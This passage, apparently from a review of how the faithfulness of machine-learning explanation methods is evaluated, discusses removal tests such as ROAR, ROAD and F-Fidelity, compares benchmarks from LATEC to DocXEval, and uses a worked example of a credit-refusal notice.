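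The argument is convincing for the loan example, where every score is exact, so noise cannot explain the conflict between metrics. It is harder to apply to large networks. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* that metrics conflict there too, but some of that conflict may come from the model's erratic responses to damaged inputs. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of baseline value could count as either part of the claim or a source of measurement error, depending on the case. Their scheme covers only tests that leave the model unchanged, which excludes the retraining tests below.

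### Credit refusals in the United States

A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of Regulation B, which governs these notices, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its separate guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but this requirement still stands. Shanklin and colleagues use the notices to examine how far a real setting can narrow the choice of metric.

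Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed in 2022, and that the bank later applied to patent. The procedure groups related features into factors that a notice to an applicant can name, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with a reference applicant whom the lender would approve, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the procedure ranks possible notices of a fixed length exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would, although Nair and colleagues did not present it as a faithfulness metric.

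The purposes of a refusal notice favour using someone who only just qualifies as the reference profile. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and Congress also meant it to help people see where they fell short. The official interpretation gives weaker support. One of its examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but it also allows comparison with the average of all applicants. Nair and colleagues' procedure permits a borderline reference, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. An applicant compared with that profile could be told of a "shortfall" that many approved borrowers share.

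The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. A past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

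Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone does not solve the problem, because it ignores penalties that either of two factors can trigger. Both problems arise with the four warning signs. A Shapley notice with two reasons would list the two missed payments, although clearing up only one of them would not lower the score and a smaller loan would lower it by 0.3. A notice based on single changes would list the short history and the large loan but omit the missed payments, which account for 0.4. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open, and they do not examine whether the setting justifies how the procedure defines a good response or how it combines comparisons.

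### Inputs the model has never seen

Setting a warning sign such as missed payments to 0 produces an ordinary applicant, because many people have no missed payments. But if half the pixels in a photograph are painted grey, the model's output may change because the image is unusual rather than because those pixels mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, and it is still the main objection to removal tests.

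Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the fall in accuracy after removing pixels occurs because the network wasn't trained on such images. The image classifier ResNet-50 got 76.68% of test photographs from the ImageNet collection right. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, recovering more than four fifths of the lost accuracy. So the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to recognise the object.

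A better baseline value makes the test slightly more reliable. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compares four settings of one removal metric, IROF (Iterative Removal of Features), on satellite images with many colour bands, and gives each setting a reliability score. Removing the most relevant areas first scored 0.58 with random values as the baseline, 0.61 with black and 0.64 with the average. Keeping the average but removing the least relevant areas first raised the score to 0.75, so the order of removal mattered more than the baseline. The paper suggests this is because large parts of a satellite image contain similar information, so the prediction may hold up after the most relevant part is removed, as it does when only one of the two missed payments is removed in the loan example.

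### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), includes retraining in the test. For each explainer, they computed an attribution for every training and test image and replaced the 10% of pixels ranked highest in each with the average colour. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeated this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time. Low accuracy counts in the explainer's favour, because it suggests that replacing the pixels it ranked highest harms even a network trained on images altered in the same way.

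One experiment compared removing features with and without retraining the model, using artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

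Hooker and colleagues compared explainers on three collections of photographs with two controls that ignore the model: a random choice of pixels and a filter that picks out edges. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of the gradient method) all did worse than the random choice at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of 15 noisy copies of the image, did no better. But squaring the 15 attributions before averaging them (SmoothGrad-Squared), or taking their variance (VarGrad), did far better than random. Squaring a single attribution helped only slightly. The researchers could not fully explain the difference, though they noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

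ROAR takes a lot of compute. The study covered 18 explainers and variants and needed 540 altered datasets. Some of these were for an opposite test, which keeps the top pixels and removes the rest, but this test found little difference between the explainers.

A more serious problem is that the retrained network is not the one that was explained. In the earlier example, the model refuses everyone without a car. Suppose the lender's past decisions all followed that rule. A faithful explanation would identify car ownership as the feature the model uses. If we delete that column and retrain, the new model will learn to use employment instead, which matches the decision for 95 of the 100 past applicants. Accuracy falls by only five points, although the original model depended entirely on the deleted column. If employment matched car ownership perfectly, accuracy would not fall at all.

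Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model and that redundant features are a problem, but they argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give a small counterexample. The correct label always equals the first of two features, and the second is a coin toss. A rule that always selects the first feature gets the best possible ROAR score, because removing that feature destroys all information about the label. The rule does not depend on the model, so it would get the same score for a bad model that used only the coin toss.

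For this reason, *GANMEX* (2020) treats ROAR mainly as an indication of how well an explainer finds a dataset's key features. Dembinsky and colleagues add that retraining tests do not directly assess the explanation of a particular input. A refused applicant, for example, cannot use ROAR to check whether the stated reason for their refusal is true. Sarpong and Commey still count ROAR among the more defensible tests because it explicitly controls for unfamiliar inputs.

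### ROAD: fill the gaps so that they don't show

Retraining also creates a new problem. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warned that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which a model classifies whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, and a good explainer marks the object. ROAR paints over the object, but the retrained network can still answer correctly by detecting which side is painted. Its accuracy stays high, so the good explainer gets a bad score.

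To measure how much a mask's shape reveals about an image's class, Rong and colleagues trained a network only on masks, black-and-white maps of the pixels an explainer had selected. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with one explainer's masks, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures.

They separate the effects with information theory, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If x′ is the altered image, C the class and M the mask, then

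I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The ROAR score depends largely on I(x′; C), the information about the class that a retrained network can extract from the modified image. The test ought to measure I(x′; C | M), the information in the remaining pixels beyond what the mask provides. But I(x′; C) also includes I(M; C), the information in the mask's shape, minus I(M; C | x′). The subtracted term can cancel this leak only if the mask is hard to reconstruct from the image. When every removed pixel has the same colour, a small network can identify the removed pixels with almost no errors, so the subtracted term is close to zero and nearly all of the leak enters the score.

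Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes removed pixels less conspicuous by replacing each with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averages. Because the filled image is also closer to a normal photograph, ROAD tests the original model without retraining it.

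Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers twice, first by removing the most relevant pixels first and then by removing the least relevant first. When a fixed colour filled the removed pixels, the two rankings had almost no correlation (−0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without). With the new filling method, the correlation rose to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant were. Testing one explainer took about 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

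These figures show that ROAD is consistent, not that it is correct. The loan example has no leaking mask and no unfamiliar input, yet removing the most relevant sign first and removing the least relevant first still lead to different winners. (The second order retraces the insertion curve backwards.) Some disagreement between the orders is therefore legitimate, and Rong and colleagues suggest a reason, which is that an explainer might be especially good at spotting irrelevant pixels. *H-Sets* (2026), which chose ROAD over ROAR because retraining takes a lot of computation, reports only one order on the grounds that both give the same results, but a correlation of 0.58 does not justify that.

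ROAD does not fully solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs either, because a picture with half its pixels smoothed over is still odd. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) uses ROAD as an additional check on satellite images of burn scars and cautions that it reduces such effects without removing them all. The paper compares nine explainers. Five of them, including Integrated Gradients, had deletion areas between 0.128 and 0.135, each with a reported variability of about 0.006, so the test cannot rank these five.

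In a study updated in 2026, Song and colleagues found a more serious weakness. Blurring a finished attribution map, or replacing each value with the highest one nearby, usually improved its score. Neither operation uses the model or the picture, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, neither can add information about how the model works. They made 81 comparisons for each operation and each test, covering three image collections, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal.

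| Test | Better score after taking the local maximum | Better score after blurring |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

Blurring could genuinely improve a map, just as averaging several noisy thermometer readings usually gives a value closer to the true temperature without adding information. Another of Song and colleagues' experiments is less open to this objection. They ran ROAR on photographs of birds using random masks, which contain no information about any model. The retrained network reached 71% accuracy after they removed half of each picture as scattered pixels, but only 28% after they removed half as a single rectangle. A rectangle can hide an entire bird, whereas a network can infer scattered pixels from their neighbours. ROAR therefore gives better scores to compact masks, whether or not they contain any information about the model.

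This may partly explain Hooker and colleagues' ranking, since SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were the methods that removed whole objects. Across explainers, a measure of how speckled the maps were accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. Grad-CAM was an exception to the effect of blurring, probably because its maps are already coarse. Many of the individual improvements were small, and all the tests used images. Song and colleagues would keep ROAR and ROAD but recommend reporting the speckle measure next to the score. A random mask similar in shape to each explainer's would be a stronger control than the random pixels Hooker and colleagues used.

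Some researchers now regenerate the input without the content being tested, instead of patching over that content. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a test that does this and compares the result with that of deleting the same number of items at random. The comparison controls for the amount of content removed, but not necessarily for its shape.

### F-Fidelity: teach a copy to expect gaps

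In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) copy the model and, without using the explainer, continue training the copy on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share of each input. Because the parts are random, their positions reveal nothing about the class. One copy works for every explainer, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

The test then removes a random selection of the features that the explanation calls important, and never more than the copy saw missing in training. If an explanation names s of an input's N features, the normal share to remove is α and the limit in training was β, the test removes the share

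min(α, βN/s).

Suppose an explanation marks 400 of 1,000 pixels as important and α is one half. The test would normally remove 200 pixels, but if the copy was trained with at most 10% of pixels missing, the test removes only 100. The score is the copy's accuracy on complete inputs minus its accuracy after the removals, so a large difference suggests a good explanation. A companion score uses the removal of features marked as unimportant, where a small difference suggests a good explanation.

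To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to explanations from a good explainer, producing six versions. They assumed that more noise made the explanations worse and ranked the versions accordingly. The table gives the correlation between that ranking and each metric's ranking when the test removes important pixels, with signs adjusted so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse. The images come from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

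| Metric | SmoothGrad-Squared maps | Grad-CAM maps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 |
| Partial random removal, no extra training | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For Grad-CAM, plain removal and ROAR gave noisier explanations better scores, and only F-Fidelity put them in roughly the right order. For SmoothGrad-Squared, removing a random part of the explanation was enough, and the extra training added nothing. All four metrics did perfectly on both kinds of map when the test removed unimportant pixels, so the difficulty comes from removing the pixels the model needs most. Each test ranks only six versions, so a few swapped places change the correlation considerably.

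ROAR's failure on Grad-CAM is puzzling because Song and colleagues found that breaking up a mask makes its ROAR score worse. Noise breaks up a compact map, but here the noisier maps scored better. The bias evidently depends on the dataset and the explainer, so a simple adjustment can't correct for it.

The extra work seems unnecessary for text. Plain removal recovered the order almost perfectly on film-review sentences and yes-or-no questions, because the language models in those tests were robust to missing words. Zheng and colleagues recommend first masking random parts of the input and checking the model's accuracy. A plain removal test is enough if accuracy hardly falls, but F-Fidelity is safer if it drops sharply.

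F-Fidelity has a milder form of ROAR's weakness, because both accuracy figures in its score come from the retrained copy. The copy starts from the original model's weights, so it probably resembles the original more than a network trained from scratch would. But training on damaged inputs encourages a model to rely on more features, since any one of them may be missing. If the original classifier recognised huskies only by the snow, the copy may have learned to use the dog's features as well, and a faithful explanation that highlights the snow would then score too low.

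One solution is to make the copy the model that people use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies this idea to RoBERTa, a language model originally trained to fill in masked words. When developers adapt it to a task such as classifying reviews, they also mask random words in the examples. The finished model handles inputs with missing words normally, so a removal test can examine the model that makes the predictions, without retraining. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked inputs were no longer unfamiliar to the model. Only whoever trains the model can use this method. An outside auditor who can only send applications to the lender's system and read the replies still has to choose a baseline value and hope that the system handles it sensibly.

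## Comparative benchmarks on real datasets

A removal test gives one score to one explanation. To choose between explainers, people need to know which does best on data and models like their own, so researchers rank many explainers across many tests. These rankings are consistent on a few points, but the top-ranked explainer often changes with the data, the metric and the settings.

### From a grid of scores to a ranking

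Researchers usually choose several datasets, train a few models on each, explain a sample of the models' outputs with every explainer and score each explanation with every metric. Klein and colleagues ran a very large comparison of this kind, called LATEC, with nine datasets, three models per dataset, 17 explainers and 20 metrics. Some explainers only work with certain models or data, which left 378 combinations of dataset, model and explainer. Using all 20 metrics on each gives 7,560 combinations, each with scores for 50 inputs.

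Researchers can't compare 378,000 scores individually, so they have to combine them, and the method they choose can determine which explainer comes first. Suppose explainer A has infidelity scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 40 on three datasets, and explainer B has 0.2, 0.2 and 30, where lower is better. B has the better mean, 10.1 against 13.4, but A has the better median and wins on two of the three datasets. Ranking the explainers on each dataset prevents a dataset with large scores from dominating the result, but it hides the size of each difference.

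Sample size matters because scores vary a lot from one input to the next. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average over 50 inputs has a standard error of about 0.085. The averages of two explainers would then need to differ by about 0.24 before we could comfortably rule out chance.

Some metrics also need rescaling before they are averaged across datasets. One common complexity metric, the entropy of an explanation, is highest when all features get equal importance. Its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of features, so it can reach 7.5 on a table with 1,776 features but only 1.4 on a table with four. Without rescaling, explanations for wide tables will tend to look more complex regardless of which explainer is used.

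### An early benchmark on income and credit data

In their 2021 survey, Bodria and colleagues benchmarked explanation methods on two public tabular datasets, "adult", where models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and "german", where they predict credit risk. They trained a logistic regression and two ensembles of decision trees, XGBoost and CatBoost, on each dataset. They then explained 50 test records with LIME, SHAP, Anchors and LORE.

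The faithfulness metric measures the correlation between the importance of features and the effect of removing them. It ranges from −1 to 1. The study could apply it only to LIME and SHAP, because rules do not assign numbers to features. Higher values are better in every column of the table.

| Data and model | Fidelity: LIME | Fidelity: SHAP | Fidelity: Anchors | Fidelity: LORE | Faithfulness: LIME | Faithfulness: SHAP |
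|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| adult, XGBoost | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| adult, CatBoost | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| german, logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| german, XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| german, CatBoost | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

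LIME beats SHAP on surrogate fidelity in every row, but the two columns measure different things. LIME's score comes from its own surrogate. SHAP doesn't provide a surrogate of this kind, so Bodria and colleagues trained an extra classifier on the sum of each record's SHAP values. SHAP's local accuracy property makes that sum equal the model's output minus a constant, so a simple threshold should reproduce every decision. For logistic regression they used the linear-model version of SHAP, which needs no sampling. The 0.61 in the first row therefore probably reflects a problem with the extra classifier, not with SHAP's explanations.

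SHAP has higher faithfulness in five of the six rows. By a rough calculation from the standard deviations, which run from 0.21 to 0.63, four of those leads are well beyond chance. SHAP's lead on german with CatBoost and LIME's lead on german with logistic regression could easily be noise. Even SHAP's best score, 0.44, is a modest correlation. Bodria and colleagues also used a different SHAP algorithm for each model, so the SHAP columns cover three algorithms: a version for linear models, a version for trees and the model-agnostic Kernel SHAP.

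Bodria and colleagues measured stability on 30 records by the largest relative change in the explanation, so lower values mean more stable explanations. On adult, SHAP had the lowest values, between 0.03 and 2.2, while LIME ranged from 0.35 to 24. On german, LIME had lower values than SHAP for all three models, although the two were almost equal for logistic regression. LORE's values on german were all above 600. Bodria and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was remarkably stable. The gap between LORE's rules and the attributions from SHAP and LIME is hard to interpret, because the metric depends on how researchers turn an explanation into numbers. For example, doubling every attribution doubles the score without changing which features matter.

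SHAP and LIME took at most a few seconds per explanation, while Anchors took 2 to 35 seconds and LORE took 2 to 50.

### The same numbers, read the other way

In *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods* (2022), Naretto, Bodria and colleagues extended this work by adding compas, a dataset on reoffending, and DALEX, an explainer that splits a prediction into contributions from each feature. They concluded that, for tabular data, rule-based explainers do best and LORE's stability is "extremely good".

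That verdict depends on a misreading of the stability metric. Naretto and colleagues treat a higher value as better, but under the formula a higher value means that the explanations changed more. They use the same formula as the 2021 survey, and the stability figures for LIME, SHAP, Anchors and LORE on adult and german are the same apart from rounding. LORE's score of 757 on german with CatBoost therefore means that its explanations changed far more than LIME's, which scored 2.5. LORE has the highest value, and so the worst stability, in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and model. The confusion may have started in the survey, which describes high values as good in the section defining the metric and as bad in the section on results.

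Fidelity alone does not support the verdict either. On compas, LIME scores between 0.95 and 0.98, LORE between 0.81 and 0.87, and Anchors between 0.22 and 0.67. To two decimal places, LIME equals or beats LORE in eight of the nine combinations. The finding that SHAP is more faithful than LIME did hold on compas, where SHAP led with all three models by 0.29 to 0.37.

### Images and text

Bodria and colleagues also compared nine explainers on 100 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They scored the explainers using insertion and deletion, replacing deleted pixels with black. RISE did best overall. It covers an image with thousands of random masks, records the model's output for each, and gives high importance to pixels that were visible when the output was high.

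RISE's success was partly to be expected, because Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced it together with the insertion and deletion metrics, and all three work by hiding pixels and recording the model's output. On ImageNet, RISE came first on insertion but only fifth on deletion, behind methods that pass the output or its gradients back through the network. LIME did worst on the digits, largely because it first divides an image into patches, and on very small images a single patch could cover the whole picture.

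Naretto and colleagues repeated the image tests with two more explainers. Most of the earlier scores reappear unchanged, but those for Integrated Gradients improved a lot. They do not comment on the improvement.

| Test | Good score | Integrated Gradients, 2021 | Integrated Gradients, 2022 | RISE, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, insertion | High | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, deletion | Low | 0.148 | 0.118 | 0.124 |
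| ImageNet, insertion | High | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, deletion | Low | 0.029 | 0.019 | 0.044 |

Integrated Gradients therefore replaced RISE as the top-ranked explainer on CIFAR-10, although the datasets, network types and metrics had not changed. Naretto and colleagues tested the average rankings for significance and found that no image explainer was reliably better than all the others.

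The text results are even less informative. Bodria and colleagues scored four explainers on three datasets of film and restaurant reviews. On each dataset, the best and worst insertion scores differed by less than 0.05, with standard deviations of 0.15 or more. On one, LIME scored slightly higher on deletion (0.63), where lower is better, than on insertion (0.62). Bodria and colleagues point out that removing one word seldom changes what a sentence means.

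### OpenXAI and M4

Two later projects tried to make such comparisons easier to repeat. Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues (2022) released OpenXAI, a collection of datasets, trained models, explainers and metrics with public leaderboards. Most of the datasets are real tabular data on subjects such as credit and reoffending. OpenXAI also includes a synthetic data generator that produces clusters of points, each with its own relevant features, so researchers know which features should matter near any point. These features are a ground truth for explanations only if the model has learned the intended pattern.

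For logistic regression, OpenXAI treats the model's coefficients as the correct explanation. This favours plain gradient explainers, which rank the features perfectly because the gradient of a logistic regression is always proportional to its coefficients. Integrated Gradients multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from the baseline. Suppose the coefficients are 2 and 1, the input is (0.1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). The gradient ranks the first feature higher, in the ratio 2 to 1. Integrated Gradients ranks the second feature higher, in the ratio 3 to 0.2, because that feature contributed most of the model's score for this input. Both explanations are accurate, but OpenXAI's test counts the Integrated Gradients explanation as a mistake.

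*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) applies one set of faithfulness metrics to explainers for image and text models, including convolutional networks and transformers. Klein and colleagues object that M4 relies mostly on metrics that work in similar ways and so produce similar rankings. Agreement between such metrics is weak evidence that the top-ranked explainer is faithful, because the metrics may share a flaw.

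### LATEC: twenty metrics instead of one or two

Klein and colleagues designed LATEC to reduce this dependence on a few metrics. They used ordinary images, three-dimensional medical scans (volumes) and point clouds, which represent objects as points in space. Each kind of data had three datasets and three types of network, one of them a transformer. Of the 20 metrics, 11 measure faithfulness, 6 stability and 3 complexity.

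To rank the explainers on a metric, they normalised the scores, took the median over 50 inputs for each combination of dataset and model, averaged those medians for one kind of data, and then converted the results to ranks. This gave each explainer one rank per metric. They reported the average and standard deviation of each explainer's ranks. The standard deviation shows how much its rank varies between metrics.

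The metrics disagree widely. For images, Integrated Gradients ranked first out of 17 methods on two of the six stability metrics and between 11th and 13th on the other four. The standard deviation of those six ranks is 5.2, compared with about 4.9 for ranks assigned at random. A method that filters a transformer's attention weights (which show how strongly the network links parts of the input) ranked first on three faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others.

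Klein and colleagues then tested whether metrics agree more than they would by chance. For each explainer, dataset and model, they used Levene's test to check whether the ranks varied significantly less than random ranks would. For images, most cases passed for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and Deep SHAP, but only about 27% passed for Occlusion, Input × Gradient, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM. Failing the test does not prove that the metrics are random, because six stability metrics give it little power to detect real agreement. Passing does not show that an explainer is good either, since the metrics agree about Kernel SHAP largely because nearly all of them rank it near the bottom.

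Part of the conflict arises because some metrics resemble certain explainers. Occlusion hides one square of the image at a time and records how much the output falls. It ranks 3rd on a faithfulness metric that also hides whole regions, but 16th, 12th and 15th on three that alter small groups of pixels. Metrics also resemble each other, but ROAD, which tries to correct the flaws of ordinary deletion tests, gives rankings that correlate negatively with those from such tests.

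#### Which explainers did well

LATEC's main recommendation is Expected Gradients, also called Gradient SHAP. It averages Integrated Gradients over many baseline inputs, so users don't have to choose one. Klein and colleagues report that it consistently ranks among the best for faithfulness and stability. But for images it came last on all three complexity metrics. In a test of its settings, adding more noise made its explanations significantly simpler and more stable.

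The recommendation is weaker for point clouds, where Expected Gradients had an average faithfulness rank of 8.0 out of 14, slightly below the middle. Its lead on stability for images is also partly due to three closely related metrics that all rank it first. If those three count as one metric, Expected Gradients still leads, but its average rank worsens from 4.2 to 5.75, and Guided Backprop rises from seventh place to second, at 6.3.

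Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, gave the simplest explanations for images and volumes but scored poorly on faithfulness. Klein and colleagues suspect it marks too few features. They also distrust their own complexity metrics, which treat every pixel separately. Grad-CAM's single smooth patch counts as complex because it covers thousands of pixels, though a person would probably find it easier to read than a scatter of isolated dots.

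LATEC's rankings changed little between datasets of the same kind or between types of network, except for Grad-CAM and its relatives, and for LRP, which needed different rules for transformers. Rankings changed a great deal between kinds of data. LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank of 17 explainers on images and the best of 14 on point clouds. Someone with a new set of photographs can therefore learn something from LATEC's image results, but the benchmark is of very little use for tabular data such as loan applications, which it does not include.

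#### How far the settings explain the results

LIME may have done poorly on images because it was given too few altered copies of each image, not because the method is flawed. Klein and colleagues divided each image into a grid of roughly 200 patches but gave LIME and Kernel SHAP only 10 altered copies per explanation. Ten observations are too few to reliably estimate a linear model's 200 coefficients. Naretto and colleagues used 5,000 copies for LIME on tables with far fewer features. LATEC's advice against both methods for complicated data may therefore apply mainly to the settings it used. Klein and colleagues checked settings for Expected Gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, but not for LIME or Kernel SHAP.

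The researchers chose the explainers' settings by looking at explanations for five inputs per dataset, which lets plausibility influence a benchmark of faithfulness. They also adjusted a metric's settings when its scores barely differed between explainers. They did this before ranking the explainers, so they weren't trying to favour a particular one, but explainers are sometimes equally good, and such tuning could exaggerate small differences. They kept only positive attributions, which for a refused loan would mean discarding every feature that counted in the applicant's favour.

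For volumes, three faithfulness metrics rank the 17 explainers in exactly the same order. Most of the ranks match the explainers' order in the paper's list, with LIME 3rd, Kernel SHAP 4th, plain gradients 5th, and so on down to raw attention in 16th place. Genuine scores would be very unlikely to produce this. More likely, many scores were tied or missing and the software ranked the explainers by their position in the list. If so, three of the eleven faithfulness votes for volumes carry no information.

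LATEC can only compare its 17 explainers with each other, so one must come first even if all of them are unfaithful. It also has no random explanation as a control, which Hooker and colleagues' retraining tests include.

### Tables and documents in 2026

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and takes the change in the model's output as that feature's importance. The researchers trained three types of model on each dataset and picked up to five records per class that all three models classified correctly, and up to five that all three misclassified. They divided the results into 20 groups, with ten bands of model F1-score for the correct predictions and ten for the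 incorrect ones.

Feature ablation scored between 0.79 and 0.99 on the main faithfulness metric, where 1 is perfect. But as Pereira and colleagues recognise, that metric also replaces features and correlates the resulting changes with the attributions, so feature ablation's attributions are almost the same as the values they are scored against. Kernel SHAP averaged between 0.21 and 0.57 and beat LIME in 19 of the 20 groups, which supports the earlier finding on income and credit data. The three explainers scored almost the same on a second faithfulness metric, which removes features in order of importance. In the group with the least accurate models, their scores on correctly classified records were 0.632, 0.634 and 0.635.

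LIME was more stable than Kernel SHAP in every group, whereas SHAP had been more stable on the adult data in 2021. The settings may explain some of this difference. In 2021, the SHAP versions used for two of the three models did not rely on random sampling. Pereira and colleagues used Kernel SHAP with 200 random samples, so part of the change they measured may come from the sampling and not the altered input. Their LIME gave weight only to copies extremely close to the original, which left it so little to learn from that it may have returned much the same weak explanation each time. Such explanations would be stable but not faithful, and LIME's faithfulness was close to zero in many groups.

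The stability figures are also inconsistent. Pereira and colleagues report the average and the largest change over 20 small alterations of each input. The largest change cannot be smaller than the average, yet in four groups LIME's mean for the largest change is lower than its mean for the average change. Pereira and colleagues must have used different alterations or scales for the two metrics.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that explanation quality depends more on the dataset's complexity than on the model's accuracy. Their best evidence is a correlation of 0.71 between the number of features and the complexity of explanations. But they measured explanation complexity with unscaled entropy, whose maximum rises with the number of features, so some of that correlation comes from the measure itself. The number of features was only weakly to moderately related to faithfulness and stability.

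*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 explainers with 17 metrics on 4 models, 8 datasets and 3 tasks. The models read scanned documents using the words, their positions on the page and the image together. In one task, the model labels every word separately, for example as a name or a total, so a single page can need hundreds of explanations.

Before scoring the explanations, they converted them all to whole words for text and square patches for images, so that explainers that score individual pixels could be compared with those that score patches. They also scaled down the totals for larger units, so that a word the model splits into three pieces doesn't gain importance just because it has three scores to add. To choose baseline values, they tested different combinations for text, layout and image by replacing 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the units at random and measuring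 how well each model still performed.

Occlusion was the most faithful and interpretable method overall. In LATEC it had only a middling average rank on images, partly because many metrics altered small groups of pixels while Occlusion scores whole squares. Using common units removes that disadvantage, but Occlusion still has an advantage on any metric that also hides parts of the input. Saifullah and colleagues found moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness and complexity metrics, but judged two others, monotonicity and a version of infidelity, unreliable.

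### Findings that recur and findings that reverse

| Finding | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP is more faithful than LIME on tables | Bodria and colleagues: 5 of 6 cases; Naretto and colleagues: all 3 new cases; Pereira and colleagues: 19 of 20 groups | Almost no difference on the second metric used by Pereira and colleagues |
| SHAP is more stable than LIME on tables | 2021 results on adult | 2021 results on german; 2026 results on 32 tables |
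| LIME does poorly on images | 2021 and 2022 results on digits; LATEC | LATEC's settings gave LIME very few samples |
| Hiding one part at a time gives the most faithful explanations | Saifullah and colleagues; Pereira and colleagues | LATEC's image results |
| Expected Gradients (Gradient SHAP) is among the best | LATEC on images and volumes | LATEC on point clouds; ninth of 11 on CIFAR-10 insertion in 2022 |
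| Combining attributions from noisy copies of an image improves faithfulness | Hooker and colleagues' retraining tests, for two variants | LATEC found no substantial improvement |

SHAP's advantage over LIME on tabular data is the best-supported result. It appears on dozens of datasets, in two separate studies and a follow-up to the first, but the evidence relies on closely related metrics that correlate attributions with the effects of removing features. The evidence on stability is too mixed to favour either method.

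### When explainers disagree about the same output

A benchmark reports averages, but a user usually has one output and perhaps two conflicting explanations of it. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists about what they would count as a disagreement and based measures on their answers. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Stricter measures also require those features to have the same rank or sign.

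Feature agreement can be zero even when both explanations are calculated exactly on the same model. In the earlier refusal with four warning signs, the two missed payments have the highest Shapley values, but removing one sign at a time produces the largest falls for the short credit history and the large loan. The top two features therefore don't overlap, and feature agreement for k = 2 is zero. Such disagreement doesn't prove that either explainer is wrong, since they may measure different things. Explainers that share an unsuitable baseline value can also agree without being faithful to the model.

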